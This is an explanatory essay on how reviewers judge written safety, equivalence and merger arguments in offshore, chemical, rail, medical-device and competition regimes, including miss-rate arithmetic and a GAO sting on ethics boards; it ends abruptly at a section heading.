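# Who judges whether an argument is adequate in argument-based regulatory regimes

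## What does it mean to regulate by argument?

In an *argument-based regime*, a firm that wants to do something hazardous or contested must argue in writing that it is acceptable, and someone else decides whether the argument is good enough. Oil companies write such arguments for their platforms, manufacturers for new medical devices, and merging companies for their deals. The firm is the argument's *author*. The *reviewer* is the person or body that assesses the argument, whether or not they also make the final decision. *Acceptance* is the formal decision to let the activity go ahead based on the argument.

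Regulation by argument relies heavily on the reviewer's skill. Even a mediocre inspector can notice when a precaution specified in law is missing, but when the law requires an argument instead, the public's protection depends on someone who can tell a sound argument from one that merely reads well.

### Naming the measure, or showing that the risk is acceptable

The older kind of rule specifies the measure an operator must take. In June 1989, within a year of the fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, the British energy secretary announced regulations requiring emergency shutdown valves on pipeline risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the lines on the seabed (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1989). Regulators can enforce such a rule largely by counting. A minister reported that operators had fitted or relocated 164 of the 192 valves by the end of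 March 1991, and that 25 of the 28 missing valves were in a single field whose affected pipelines were out of use until the valves arrived (Hansard, 1991).

The government took a different approach to valves on the seabed, further along the same pipelines. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had advised against requiring them straight away. A ministerial answer in Hansard's *Offshore Installations* explained that operators should instead demonstrate that they had made adequate provision against hazards from risers and pipelines. An operator could now fit the valve, reroute the pipe, shield the crew, or try to show that none of this was necessary. An inspector can't determine whether provision is "adequate" by counting, so someone has to read the operator's reasoning.

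The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a US study of high-hazard industries, sorts regulations by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to a risk or the whole problem. A rule requiring a particular type of valve commands a means that addresses one contributor. The duty to make a safety argument also counts as a means, because the law requires the firm to analyse and manage its risks as a whole but does not command a result. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) instead treats such an argument as being about outcomes. Both descriptions are correct, since the legal duty is to produce the argument, while the argument's conclusion concerns the absence of disaster. Disasters are too rare for anyone to measure the risk of one directly at a given site, so a reviewer's reading of the argument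 takes the place of measurement.

A regulator may give up an easily enforced rule when no single remedy suits every site. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) compares two disasters that show the difference. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only shaft, suffocating 204 miners. Two years later, new legislation required every seam to have at least two outlets, a remedy that suited every mine. In 1974 a badly designed modification at the Flixborough chemical plant failed and released several tonnes of cyclohexane, which exploded. Major accidents of this sort happen when several faults coincide, and the next one will probably involve a different combination. So the regulations that eventually followed required manufacturers to identify their own major hazards and show that these were under control.

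Regulators also know less than the firms. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, argues that a government new to offshore oil starts well behind the industry and then has to keep up with changing technology. Britain's attempt at detailed rules supports this. After the enabling act of 1971, officials took until 1980 to issue eleven sets of regulations, and the set on well control came last, when some of the largest fields were already producing. Cullen also complained that firms working to detailed rules may put compliance ahead of safety and pass over sound innovations, as Vielvoye (1990) reported when the inquiry's findings came out.

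Firms can also dispute whether a rule applies to them. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) describes how US regulators proposed $87 million in new fines against BP over its Texas City refinery, the site of an earlier disaster. In one dispute, over the standard for existing relief valves, BP argued that the standard was only a recommended practice and that most American refineries did not meet it either. A general duty leaves less room for that defence. Britain's general duty requires firms to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (*ALARP*), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would grossly exceed the benefit. Hopkins concedes that the test is vague and that courts rely on good industry practice to decide what it requires.

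Regulating by argument gives up some advantages of specific rules, which Cullen granted are easier to understand and to enforce consistently. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) notes that detailed British rules on power presses were widely reputed to have cut accidents dramatically, at least when backed by active inspectors. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* found that claims for and against each type of regulation are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research on which works where is lacking. Most regimes combine specific rules with a required argument. In Britain, riser valves remain a legal requirement, according to *Investigations into the immediate and underlying causes of failures* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. An operator there must also write the argument.

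### Three kinds of argument

In a *safety case*, the author uses evidence and step-by-step reasoning to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and they later spread to offshore oil, railways and other industries. AI developers now write a related document, the *risk report*, in which they argue how much risk their models pose. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator must give "sufficient particulars to demonstrate", among other things, that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and arranged suitable measures against them. Buhl and colleagues describe the working assumption this way: the system is unsafe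 until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

In the US, a manufacturer can get clearance for a medical device through a *510(k)* submission, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, an earlier device already legally on the market. The manufacturer bears the burden of showing this, as the Food and Drug Administration's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) makes clear. According to Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98% of devices needing premarket review took this route. The manufacturer can rely more on the predicate's safety record and less on new clinical evidence, so much of the review concerns the differences between the two devices. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, cites metal-on-metal hip implants as a case where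 failure to appreciate those differences harmed patients. Europe has no 510(k). Most devices there above the lowest risk class are reviewed by a *notified body*, a usually private organisation that national authorities designate to certify devices and that the manufacturer pays.

A *merger filing* is the notice that companies send to a competition authority before they complete a deal above a certain size. In it they report mostly facts, such as what they sell and what they wrote internally about the deal. Their lawyers and economists often argue separately that the merger will not substantially lessen competition, for example because customers have other suppliers or because new rivals could enter the market. This argument is a forecast, so nobody can check it with a physical test. The companies' burden is also lighter than it is offshore, because a US agency that wants to block a merger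 has to make its own case before a judge.

### The parts of an argument

Suppose an offshore operator claims that a gas fire on the process deck cannot reach the crew quarters, because the fire would burn out before the wall between the deck and the quarters failed. The operator argues that a shutdown valve would cut off the gas within a minute and that, according to a computer model, the gas left in the pipework would then burn for at most 40 minutes. A laboratory found that the wall resists fire for 120 minutes.

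| Part | In the example | Where a reviewer could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: what the author wants the reviewer to believe | A gas fire cannot reach the crew quarters | Smoke could kill the crew with no flame near them, so the claim may be true and still too narrow |
| Evidence: the tests, records and data | The wall test and the fire model | The laboratory tested a new panel; fitters have since drilled cable holes through the real wall |
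| Inference: the step from evidence to claim | The fire lasts 40 minutes and the wall 120, so the wall outlasts the fire | The test used a furnace, and a pressurised jet of burning gas may break through sooner |
| Assumptions: what the author takes for granted | The valve closes, and the wall is intact when the fire starts | The valve may stick, or an explosion may crack the wall first |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a *defeater*, a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference may fail. All of them are reasons to doubt that the numbers 40 and 120 describe this platform on the night of the fire, though everyone agrees that 40 is less than 120. The sticking valve is a realistic concern, since a preliminary survey by HSE found about 180 failures of riser shutdown valves, in tests or in real use.

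Wilkinson describes a real platform similar to the invented one. Its main gas export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the accommodation block. A quantitative risk assessment, which is a numerical estimate that draws on equipment failure rates, put the risk low enough to justify making no changes. Good engineering practice favoured changes, and the platform eventually got stronger blast walls, an automatic system for releasing the pressure, and firmer pipe supports. Wilkinson also doubts that failure rates from valves in general hold for the very large, individually made shutdown valves found offshore. This doubt is a defeater for the inference from the data to those valves, even if the data are flawless.

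### Four tasks of review

People tend to speak of "reviewing" an argument as one activity, but it contains four, and they call for different skills.

*Checking completeness* means asking whether the file contains everything it should. The FDA does this for a 510(k) before any substantive review. In its guidance, the FDA calls this step "acceptance review", which is confusing because passing it does not clear the device for sale.

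*Checking facts* means asking whether the statements in the file are true of the actual installation, device or market, for example whether anyone has drilled through the wall. This usually takes a visit or an independent source of data. Wilkinson reports well-managed installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose safety cases made conditions look better than they were. Sometimes much of this checking happens only after acceptance.

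*Checking inferences* means asking whether the claim would follow if every stated fact were true. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* distinguishes facts from arguments and says that factual information must be detailed enough to support the arguments. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* treats a demonstration as deficient if, for example, weak hazard identification probably invalidates the decisions based on it. A site visit will not reveal such a fault. Finding it requires someone who could have done the analysis and can think of the hazard that the author left out.

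*Deciding* means judging whether what the argument establishes is enough. Even a flawless safety case leaves some risk, and someone with authority must decide whether a further precaution is worth its cost. Buhl and colleagues therefore separate the reviewer from the decision-maker, though they note that a regulator sometimes fills both roles.

When an organisation doesn't separate these tasks, people can mistake work on the easy ones for work on the hard ones. For example, a reviewer may spend months on missing appendices and never ask about the jet of burning gas. Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what the author already believed.

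### The arithmetic of review

How much harm does a weak reviewer do? Suppose that a share *b* of submissions is bad, in the sense that the argument does not establish its claim. Reviewers accept a share *m* of the bad ones; this is the *miss rate*. They also wrongly reject a share *r* of the good ones. Accepted bad arguments then make up *bm* of all submissions, and accepted good ones make up (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*), so that

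bad share of accepted arguments = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose reviewers receive 100 arguments, of which 20 are bad (*b* = 0.2). They accept 40% of the bad ones (*m* = 0.4) and reject 10% of the good ones (*r* = 0.1), so they accept 8 bad arguments and 72 good ones. Bad arguments then make up 10% of those accepted, compared with 20% if there were no review. If the miss rate *m* rises to 0.7, reviewers accept 14 bad arguments and the bad share rises to about 16%. At *m* = 0.9 it is back to 20%, because reviewers now accept bad and good arguments at the same rate and their verdict carries no information.

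The decline is hard to see from outside. The overall acceptance rate rises only from 80% to 86% as *m* goes from 0.4 to 0.7, and authors writing better arguments could just as easily explain that rise. A platform can also be safe even when the argument for it is bad, as Wilkinson's mismatches show, so years may pass without an accident that reveals the error.

The formula also treats *b*, the bad share of submissions, as fixed, and it probably isn't. Wilkinson thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it. One operator, with safety case regulations on the way, moved its crew accommodation to a separate structure 70 metres from the main complex. But Wilkinson also holds that operators prepare rigorously because they expect a competent regulator to challenge them. If authors learn that reviewers miss 70% of bad arguments and *b* doubles to 0.4, the bad share of accepted arguments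 reaches 34%. Resubmission can also raise that share. Suppose authors resubmit every rejected argument once, unchanged, and a new reviewer judges it independently. A miss rate of 0.4 then becomes 0.64 over the two rounds, and the bad share of accepted arguments rises from the original 10% to about 14%.

Three things could raise the miss rate. One is lack of capacity, where the regulator has too few people, too little time or too little expertise to review the arguments it receives. Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), warn that regulation through management systems will disappoint where the regulator cannot audit and inspect. Hopkins wants reviewers who can talk as equals to company risk managers, which means paying them far more than regulators usually do.

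Another is *capture*, in which a reviewer's judgment shifts towards the interests of the firms reviewed. This can happen without bribes or even bad faith. Paterson recalls that two dissenting members of a committee that reported on British offshore safety in 1980 raised the possibility of "shared values and membership of closed groups" between the regulator and the industry.

The last is *standards drift*, a gradual change in the evidence that reviewers accept, without an explicit decision to change the standard. The 510(k) process makes drift possible because a cleared device can serve as the predicate for a later one, and small differences can add up along the chain. Drift is also the hardest of the three to detect with the formula, because what counts as "bad" changes as the reviewers' standards change. Judged by their current standards, reviewers may be missing no more than before.

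## Who decides in each regime, and by what test?

One official, a team or separate organisations can carry out the review tasks. Regimes also differ in what the decision maker must find before saying yes, and in what happens if a deadline passes without an objection.

### British offshore installations

After the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen wanted a single body to regulate offshore health and safety. According to Barrell (1992), he wanted it to be a separate division of HSE that did nothing else and employed its own specialist inspectors. Until then, the regulator had been the Department of Energy, which also licensed oil production. Cullen also recommended that no new installation start up until the regulator had accepted its safety case, as the minister told Parliament in Hansard (1990). Ministers agreed to all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, and a written answer in Hansard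 (1991) confirmed that the safety case duty would cover mobile installations as well as fixed ones. The first safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to HSE.

A safety case now passes through four main roles, set out in HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021). *Topic assessors* are specialists who each review one subject in the case. An *assessment manager* tells them what to look at, collects their findings and writes a recommendation, which a *case manager* approves. A *decision maker* then checks that the team has assessed the case adequately and accepts or refuses it.

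The team spends the first two weeks on an initial review and can send back a case that has little prospect of acceptance. The topic assessors then put their objections in writing, and the operator answers them. HSE has separate procedures for differences of professional judgement and for decisions that are "finely balanced". The target for a decision is day 90, or day 180 for a production installation. If HSE misses the target, the operator still has to wait, because operating without an accepted case is an offence.

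Splitting the reading among specialists means that each part of the argument is read by someone who understands it. But topic assessors must stay within the scope they are given, and they need not reassess anything that HSE has accepted before. On the invented platform from the previous section, an explosion might crack the fire wall before the fire starts. A structural specialist could be satisfied with the wall and a process specialist with the shutdown valve. Unless the assessment manager thinks of the explosion, or one of the specialists looks beyond the assigned topic, it may go unmentioned.

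HSE has also written down what the decision maker should look for. According to HSE, a case is acceptable if it contains the required facts, if it shows no signs of more than trivial law-breaking (or includes a plan to put right whatever it does show), and if its demonstrations are not "deficient". A demonstration is deficient if any of these is true:

- the management system is unlikely to ensure that the operator complies with the law;
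- the audit arrangements are unlikely to achieve what a safety audit is for;
- the operator has identified hazards or assessed risks so poorly that decisions based on that work are probably invalid;
- further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable.

This test is less strict than the word "demonstrate" suggests. HSE takes the word to mean "show" rather than "prove", and advises inspectors to exercise professional judgement rather than scrutinise extensively. Accepting a case doesn't involve verifying the facts in it, and doesn't mean that the installation is safe. An inspector could accept the fire argument and only learn about the holes in the wall on a later visit. HSE wrote this guidance for the 2005 regulations, which now apply only to internal waters such as estuaries and sea lochs. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* describes the principles as broadly the same under the 2015 regulations,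 which cover the open sea.

The last item on the list is the reviewer's part in the ALARP test. An operator who claims to have done everything reasonably practicable is wrong if one more worthwhile precaution exists, so the reviewer needs to find only one. That takes imagination, and the reviewer must then argue about the precaution's cost. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Suppose a stronger blast wall would cost £3 million and prevent £1 million worth of harm over the platform's life. The wall would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the operator can refuse to build it only if three to one is a *gross* disproportion, and the law sets no numerical threshold. A reviewer who draws the line at five to one would therefore reject the case without the wall, even though another who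 draws it at two to one would accept it.

Since 2005 the regulations have no longer included an explicit requirement for operators to demonstrate ALARP, or a requirement for a quantitative risk assessment. HSE maintains that the standard did not fall, because operators still have to meet the same duty under general safety law. But with no specific requirement for numbers, more depends on what the reviewer thinks a given hazard requires.

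HSE's powers are awkwardly timed. An operator must notify HSE of a new design early, when changes are still cheap, but HSE can only comment at that stage. The operator must consider the comments but can choose not to act on them, at the risk that HSE will refuse the operational safety case once the platform has been built. For major modifications, the operator can even begin work before HSE has accepted the revised case, as long as nobody brings the modified plant into use. A reviewer who finds a serious fault at that point has to tell the company to remove newly installed steel.

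After acceptance, the operator must review the whole case at least every five years and send HSE a summary. HSE can order an extra review if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation. When an operator makes a material change, HSE assesses only the parts of the case that cover the change. HSE may therefore read the full argument once and then only parts of it for decades, unless something prompts it to look again.

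### Australia's offshore regulator

NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety and environmental regulator, runs a similar regime and publishes how often it refuses safety cases. In 2025, it assessed 14 new safety cases and accepted 12. It also assessed 99 revised cases and accepted about 81 (NOPSEMA lowered the 99 to 94 in a later release). On the earlier figures, it refused nearly one case in five. The share of submissions with problems may be higher, because NOPSEMA counts conditional acceptance as acceptance and leaves out submissions that were recalled or cancelled.

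In Australia, NOPSEMA clearly does refuse some cases, but the figures can't show whether it refused the right ones. A reviewer who refused the 18 bad cases in every hundred would have the same refusal rate as one who refused 18 at random.

NOPSEMA must accept a safety case if the case is appropriate to the facility and its activities and contains what the regulations require, including a demonstration that the operator has reduced risks to ALARP. In 2025 it notified every operator within the set time, but this counts only the first formal notification, which may not be its final decision. If NOPSEMA misses the deadline, the case is not automatically accepted.

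Australian operators also have to resubmit their safety cases more regularly than British ones. The offshore safety regulations remade in 2024 make clear that an operator must revise its safety case at the end of every five-year period from first acceptance, even if it has already revised the case during that period (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). NOPSEMA then assesses the revision, whereas HSE gets a summary of the operator's own review.

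On paper, reviewers in both countries can later correct a mistaken decision. NOPSEMA, for example, can withdraw its acceptance of a safety case. Between 2017 and March 2026, it completed 825 assessments of new and revised cases, but asked for a revised safety case only 11 times and issued only three notices that it intended to withdraw acceptance. An operator whose case is accepted will therefore very probably keep that acceptance, so a reviewer with doubts should raise them beforehand.

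### Onshore chemical sites

British chemical plants have had to write safety cases for longer than offshore platforms have, but officials do not accept the plants' cases. Mansfield's *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* compared the two regimes in 1992, when the offshore regulations were still in draft. Cullen had broadly modelled the contents of the offshore case on the onshore one, but HSE's role differed. Onshore operators only had to "submit" their cases, and HSE commented where a case seemed inadequate, without implying that it accepted the rest.

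That distinction remains under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH). The operator of a site with large quantities of dangerous substances sends a safety report to a joint authority of HSE and the environmental regulator. The authority assesses the report and tells the operator its conclusions. The operator of a new site must wait for these conclusions before starting up, but an existing site keeps operating during the assessment. The authority must prohibit operation if the operator's measures to prevent or limit major accidents are seriously deficient.

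Doubt about an argument therefore favours the operator more onshore than offshore. An unconvinced reviewer can refuse acceptance offshore, but onshore needs grounds for a prohibition, which an unconvincing argument may not provide. The size of the hazard doesn't explain the difference because, as Mansfield pointed out, an onshore accident can injure the public, whereas offshore regulation mainly protects the workforce. One advantage of the onshore arrangement is that an operator can't answer critics by citing a certificate of acceptance, so it is harder for anyone to forget that the operator is responsible.

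### Railways

When the government broke up British Rail in 1994, it gave Railtrack, the company that owned the track and signals, the job of accepting the safety cases of the train operators that used them. HSE accepted Railtrack's own safety case. This made some engineering sense, because whoever runs the signals knows a lot about how one company's train could endanger another's. But Railtrack got much of its income from the charges that operators paid to use the track, so it was judging its customers. It could also contribute to the risks it was judging. When a train passed a red signal, for example, both the driver's training and where Railtrack had put the signal may have contributed.

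Ministers made the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000 the year after a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. The regulations transferred acceptance of operators' safety cases to HSE. In 2006, regulations implementing a European directive replaced safety cases with safety certificates for train operators and safety authorisations for the companies that manage the infrastructure. The rail regulator, now called the Office of Rail and Road, took over responsibility for railway safety from HSE that year and issues both the certificates and the authorisations.

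To get a certificate, an operator has to show that its safety management system meets the legal requirements and can control the risks of its operation. The regulator has four months to decide once it has all the information, and a new operator can't run trains in the meantime. The operator still argues in writing, but now mostly about how it manages risk and less about whether a particular set of trains and routes is safe.

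Railways often use an *independent safety assessor* to judge whether a system, such as new signalling, works safely. The assessor is an engineer or firm outside the project team who examines the safety evidence and gives an opinion on it. The developer or the buyer usually appoints and pays the assessor. For a significant change to the railway, British rules derived from a European method require the company proposing the change to have an independent body examine its risk analysis and write a report. The company then decides whether to sign a declaration that it has controlled the hazards, though a critical report can embarrass it.

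Offshore operators hire outsiders in much the same way. In Britain, an "independent competent person" examines safety-critical equipment under a scheme the operator must run. HSE can inspect this person's work, but the operator remains legally responsible for having an effective scheme. In Australia, independent validators check aspects of a facility's design and equipment. NOPSEMA received 90 proposals in 2025 about what a validator should cover. These outsiders can check facts that a regulator can't check by reading a document, but their independence depends on how the operator hires and treats them.

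### Medical devices

FDA staff both read a 510(k) submission and decide whether the new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. Under US law, the device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics. If they differ, the differences must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Because the test is relative, a device can pass by matching a mediocre predicate.

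Congress has also limited FDA staff to requesting the minimum information necessary for the decision, as FDA's *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions* (2022) explains. Suppose a reviewer worries that the coating on a new catheter could flake off in an artery. The reviewer would normally raise a minor concern with the manufacturer by phone or email, but a major one goes into a letter that puts the submission on hold until the manufacturer answers. In the letter, the reviewer should trace the request to a rule, a guidance document or a recognised standard. If none applies, the reviewer must name the specific scientific issue and give information to support the concern. A supervisor checks that the request is relevant to the decision before the letter goes out.

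These rules spare manufacturers from idle questions, and FDA notes that they don't change the legal standard for clearance. But they make some doubts easier to raise than others. A reviewer can ask about a hazard covered by a standard by citing that standard, but has to justify asking about a new one. Authors are most likely to miss new hazards. HSE's assessors need managers to approve their objections too, but an offshore operator has to show that it identified all the major hazards, including any that no standard mentions.

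The manufacturer pays a user fee and taxpayers cover the rest of FDA's costs. For some devices, the manufacturer can instead pay an accredited outside organisation to do the initial review, but FDA still makes the decision. FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time on hold. Until 1990, a manufacturer could start selling if it had heard nothing 90 days after notifying FDA. Congress then required manufacturers to wait for an FDA order clearing the device.

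In Europe, no government official decides on most individual devices. The manufacturer chooses and contracts with a notified body, whose staff examine the technical file and the manufacturer's quality system. Other staff who took no part in that assessment make the final decision on whether the device meets the safety and performance requirements of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, including whether its benefits outweigh its risks. For certain high-risk devices, a panel of independent experts can comment on the clinical evidence, and the notified body must justify any departure from the panel's advice. If the device passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration that it conforms and puts the CE mark on it.

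National authorities supervise the notified bodies and can act against a dangerous device already on sale, but their influence over any particular certificate is mostly indirect. If a notified body doesn't answer, the manufacturer has no certificate and so can't lawfully sell a new device.

### Mergers

In the US, staff at the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department's antitrust division read the filing and any arguments the companies submit. To stop a deal they think would break the law, their agency has to ask a court. The test, from the Clayton Act of 1914, is whether the effect of the merger "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". An agency typically starts by showing that the merged firm would have a large share of a concentrated market. The companies then try to rebut this, but the agency bears the final burden of persuasion.

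Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the companies must file and then wait before closing the deal, normally for 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. During that time, the agency can make a "second request" for documents and data, which extends the wait, usually until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied. If the period expires and no court has intervened, the companies may merge, but they don't get a ruling that the deal is lawful. The agency can still sue years later, though it would then have to persuade a judge to break up a working company.

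The European Commission decides merger cases itself, after an investigation by its competition staff. It doesn't need a court's approval to prohibit a merger that would "significantly impede effective competition", though the companies can go to court afterwards. The Commission has 25 working days for an initial review and normally 90 more for an in-depth one, with extensions in certain cases. If it misses the deadline, EU law treats the merger as approved, whereas the end of a US waiting period only allows the companies to close the deal.

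In Britain, different people within the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) make the two decisions on a merger. Officials review it first and refer it for an in-depth inquiry if there is a realistic prospect that it will substantially lessen competition. A group drawn from an independent panel then decides whether this is more likely than not. The Secretary of State appoints the panel's roughly 30 members, and the CMA's leaders can't take part in its decisions, according to JD Supra's *UK Government Launches Consultation Overhauling the CMA’s Competition Regime*. The separation is supposed to provide "a fresh pair of eyes", as CMS's *Wide-ranging changes proposed to the UK mergers and markets regimes* puts it. Officials who have argued that a merger looks harmful might otherwise confirm their own suspicion.

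The panel may not last much longer. Early in 2026, the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* proposed a new decision-making model that would give the CMA's board more involvement and accountability. Committees of board members, senior staff and government-appointed experts would replace the panel groups. At least half the members of each committee would come from outside the CMA's executive, according to Freshfields' *UK government heralds major changes to UK merger control regime*. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill to make the change. But on 30 October the government still listed the consultation responses as under analysis, so the panel appears to remain in place.

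The dispute is over whether it is worse for reviewers to be unaccountable or to be too close to the people who hold them to account. Ministers argue that the CMA's board should answer to Parliament for its most important decisions, and that the present split is hard to explain to foreign businesses. The CMA supports most of the reforms but thinks more sweeping changes are unnecessary. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, generally welcomes the bill but reports concerns that board members may lack the time to master individual cases, and that politics may influence decisions or seem to. The concern about politics is plausible, because in early 2025 the government unexpectedly replaced the CMA's chair while pressing the authority to do more for growth.

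All three jurisdictions have to deal with companies that admit a merger will reduce competition somewhat but argue that its savings make up for this. The US agencies' 2023 guidelines set four conditions for crediting such an *efficiency*. Say two cement makers promise to save $10 million a year by closing an old kiln. They must show that:

- they could not achieve the saving without the merger, for example by closing the kiln anyway;
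- the agency can verify the figure by a reliable method, without relying on the companies' own predictions;
- the saving would benefit customers enough to prevent the merger from reducing competition in the market concerned;
- the saving doesn't itself come from harming customers or suppliers, for instance by selling less cement at a higher price.

Reviewers can be this demanding because the companies hold most of the information and have an incentive to be optimistic. The European Commission's 2004 guidelines similarly require efficiencies to benefit consumers, be specific to the merger and be verifiable. The Commission may now give efficiencies more weight. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers from Slaughter and May describe draft guidelines that make them "a central pillar of assessment".

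### When nobody objects in time

If the regulator doesn't respond, a new platform can't go ahead, but a merger can. The choice of default matters most when reviewers can't read everything properly. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 arguments are bad, and reviewers miss 40% of the bad ones and wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. Suppose they get to only 70 of the arguments, chosen at random, before the deadline.

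If silence counts as approval, the 30 unread files go through, including 6 bad ones. Reviewers also accept, on average, 5.6 of the 14 bad arguments they read, so the effective miss rate rises from 40% to 58%. Bad arguments make up about 13.5% of everything that goes ahead, compared with 10% when reviewers read every file. If silence counts as refusal, the bad share stays at 10%, but more honest authors face delays. Only about 50 of the 80 good arguments get through on time, compared with 72 when reviewers read every file.

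Real merger reviewers screen all files quickly and spend their time on the deals that look dangerous, rather than choosing files at random, so a yes-by-default rule should do less damage than in the example. Under a no-by-default rule, someone must at least sign each approval. But every week of delay costs the author money and gives the reviewer a reason to approve something without proper scrutiny.

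### The regimes compared

Most of these reviewers get some of their money from the firms they review. Europe's notified bodies are unusual in that the firm also chooses which body to pay.

| Regime | Author | Reviewer | Decision maker | Test | Payer | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore | Operator or owner | HSE topic assessors and managers | HSE decision maker | Required facts present and no demonstration "deficient"; ALARP | Operator, through HSE's charges | Operator may not start |
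| Australian offshore | Operator | NOPSEMA | NOPSEMA | Case appropriate to the facility, with the required contents; ALARP | Industry, through levies | Operator may not start |
| British onshore chemicals | Site operator | HSE and environmental regulator | Nobody formally accepts; the same authority can prohibit operation | Measures not seriously deficient | Operator, through charges | Existing site carries on; new site waits |
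| British rail since 2006 | Train operator or infrastructure manager | Office of Rail and Road | Office of Rail and Road | Safety management system meets legal requirements | Industry, through a levy | New operator may not run trains |
| US devices, 510(k) | Manufacturer | FDA staff, sometimes after an accredited outside reviewer | FDA | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Manufacturer's fee and taxpayers | Manufacturer may not sell |
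| European devices above the lowest risk class | Manufacturer | Notified body | Notified body | Safety and performance requirements; benefits outweigh risks | Manufacturer | Manufacturer may not sell |
| US mergers | Merging companies | Federal Trade Commission or Justice Department | A court, if the agency sues | May substantially lessen competition | Buyer's filing fee and taxpayers | Deal may close; agency can still sue |
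| EU mergers | Merging companies | European Commission staff | European Commission | Significantly impedes effective competition | EU budget | EU law treats the deal as approved |
| UK mergers, in-depth stage | Merging companies | CMA staff and panel group | Panel group, pending reform | More likely than not to substantially lessen competition | Buyer's fee and taxpayers | If the CMA never refers the deal, its power to do so normally lapses four months after completion becomes public |

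## How often do reviewers catch a bad argument?

To measure how often reviewers miss bad arguments, someone has to know an argument is bad before the reviewer sees it. Regulators' records are of limited use because they list only the faults that reviewers found. A few investigators have therefore written bad arguments on purpose and sent them to real reviewers. Others have planted errors in documents, or checked whether the forecasts in accepted arguments came true.

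### One fictitious device, three ethics boards

In the US, a clinical trial of an experimental drug or device can't begin until an *institutional review board*, a type of ethics committee, has approved the trial's plan, called the protocol. The board must find, among other things, that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Many boards belong to universities, but others are independent companies.

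In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, began testing whether independent review boards would approve a dangerous protocol. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, describes the operation. Investigators with no medical expertise invented a device to help women heal after surgery and a company whose only premises were a mailbox. They left parts of the protocol vague and made the device match several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. They also forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher. They then sent the protocol to three boards, chosen because they required relatively little initial paperwork.

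Two boards asked so many questions that GAO withdrew. One had noticed a mention of animal tests and asked for the results. The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incision lines. In later interviews with GAO, the first board's manager said she had worried about infection and possibly sepsis, and an employee there called the protocol "junk". A member of the other board, who claimed 15 years' experience on it, called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it.

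The third board approved the protocol by seven votes to none. In its minutes, the board called the device "probably very safe" and stated that no risk assessment was required. The members had relied on GAO's false statement that the device already had 510(k) clearance from the FDA. Nobody at the board checked the FDA's public database for the clearance or asked to see the animal studies. The board did ask GAO to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level.

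The approving board was Coast IRB, and its chief executive told Congress that forged documents had deceived it. According to a company statement in Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), Coast asked for proof that the researcher was licensed, and GAO responded by forging a Virginia medical licence. GAO also supplied a fake 510(k) number. Coast discovered the fraud about four months after approving the trial, when the committee's request for documents prompted it to look again. It then added more verification to its procedures.

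This defence is partly right. Reviewers in many regimes take an author's facts largely on trust, as HSE does when it accepts a safety case, and none of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence. But the two boards that rejected the protocol could see, without spotting a forgery, that it contained too little evidence that the device was safe. Coast relied on one unverified fact instead of assessing the risk itself.

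GAO also tested the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees much of this research. The investigators registered a fake ethics board and named it as the reviewer for their fake company. The department approved the company's "assurance", a formal promise, required for federal funding, to follow the rules on human research. The law required officials to consider whether the named board was adequate. They told GAO that they checked whether applications were complete and met minimum standards, but not whether the information was true. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, though officials doubted that further checks would be worthwhile even with more staff.

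Representatives of one of the boards that rejected the protocol said that the assurance number the company got from that approval, and displayed on its website, had made it look credible. Such credibility can weaken a second layer of review. If two reviewers each independently miss 40% of bad arguments, 16% get past both. If the second reviewer is less careful because the first has approved, and misses 70%, then 28% get past both.

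### A fake hip and a bag of netting

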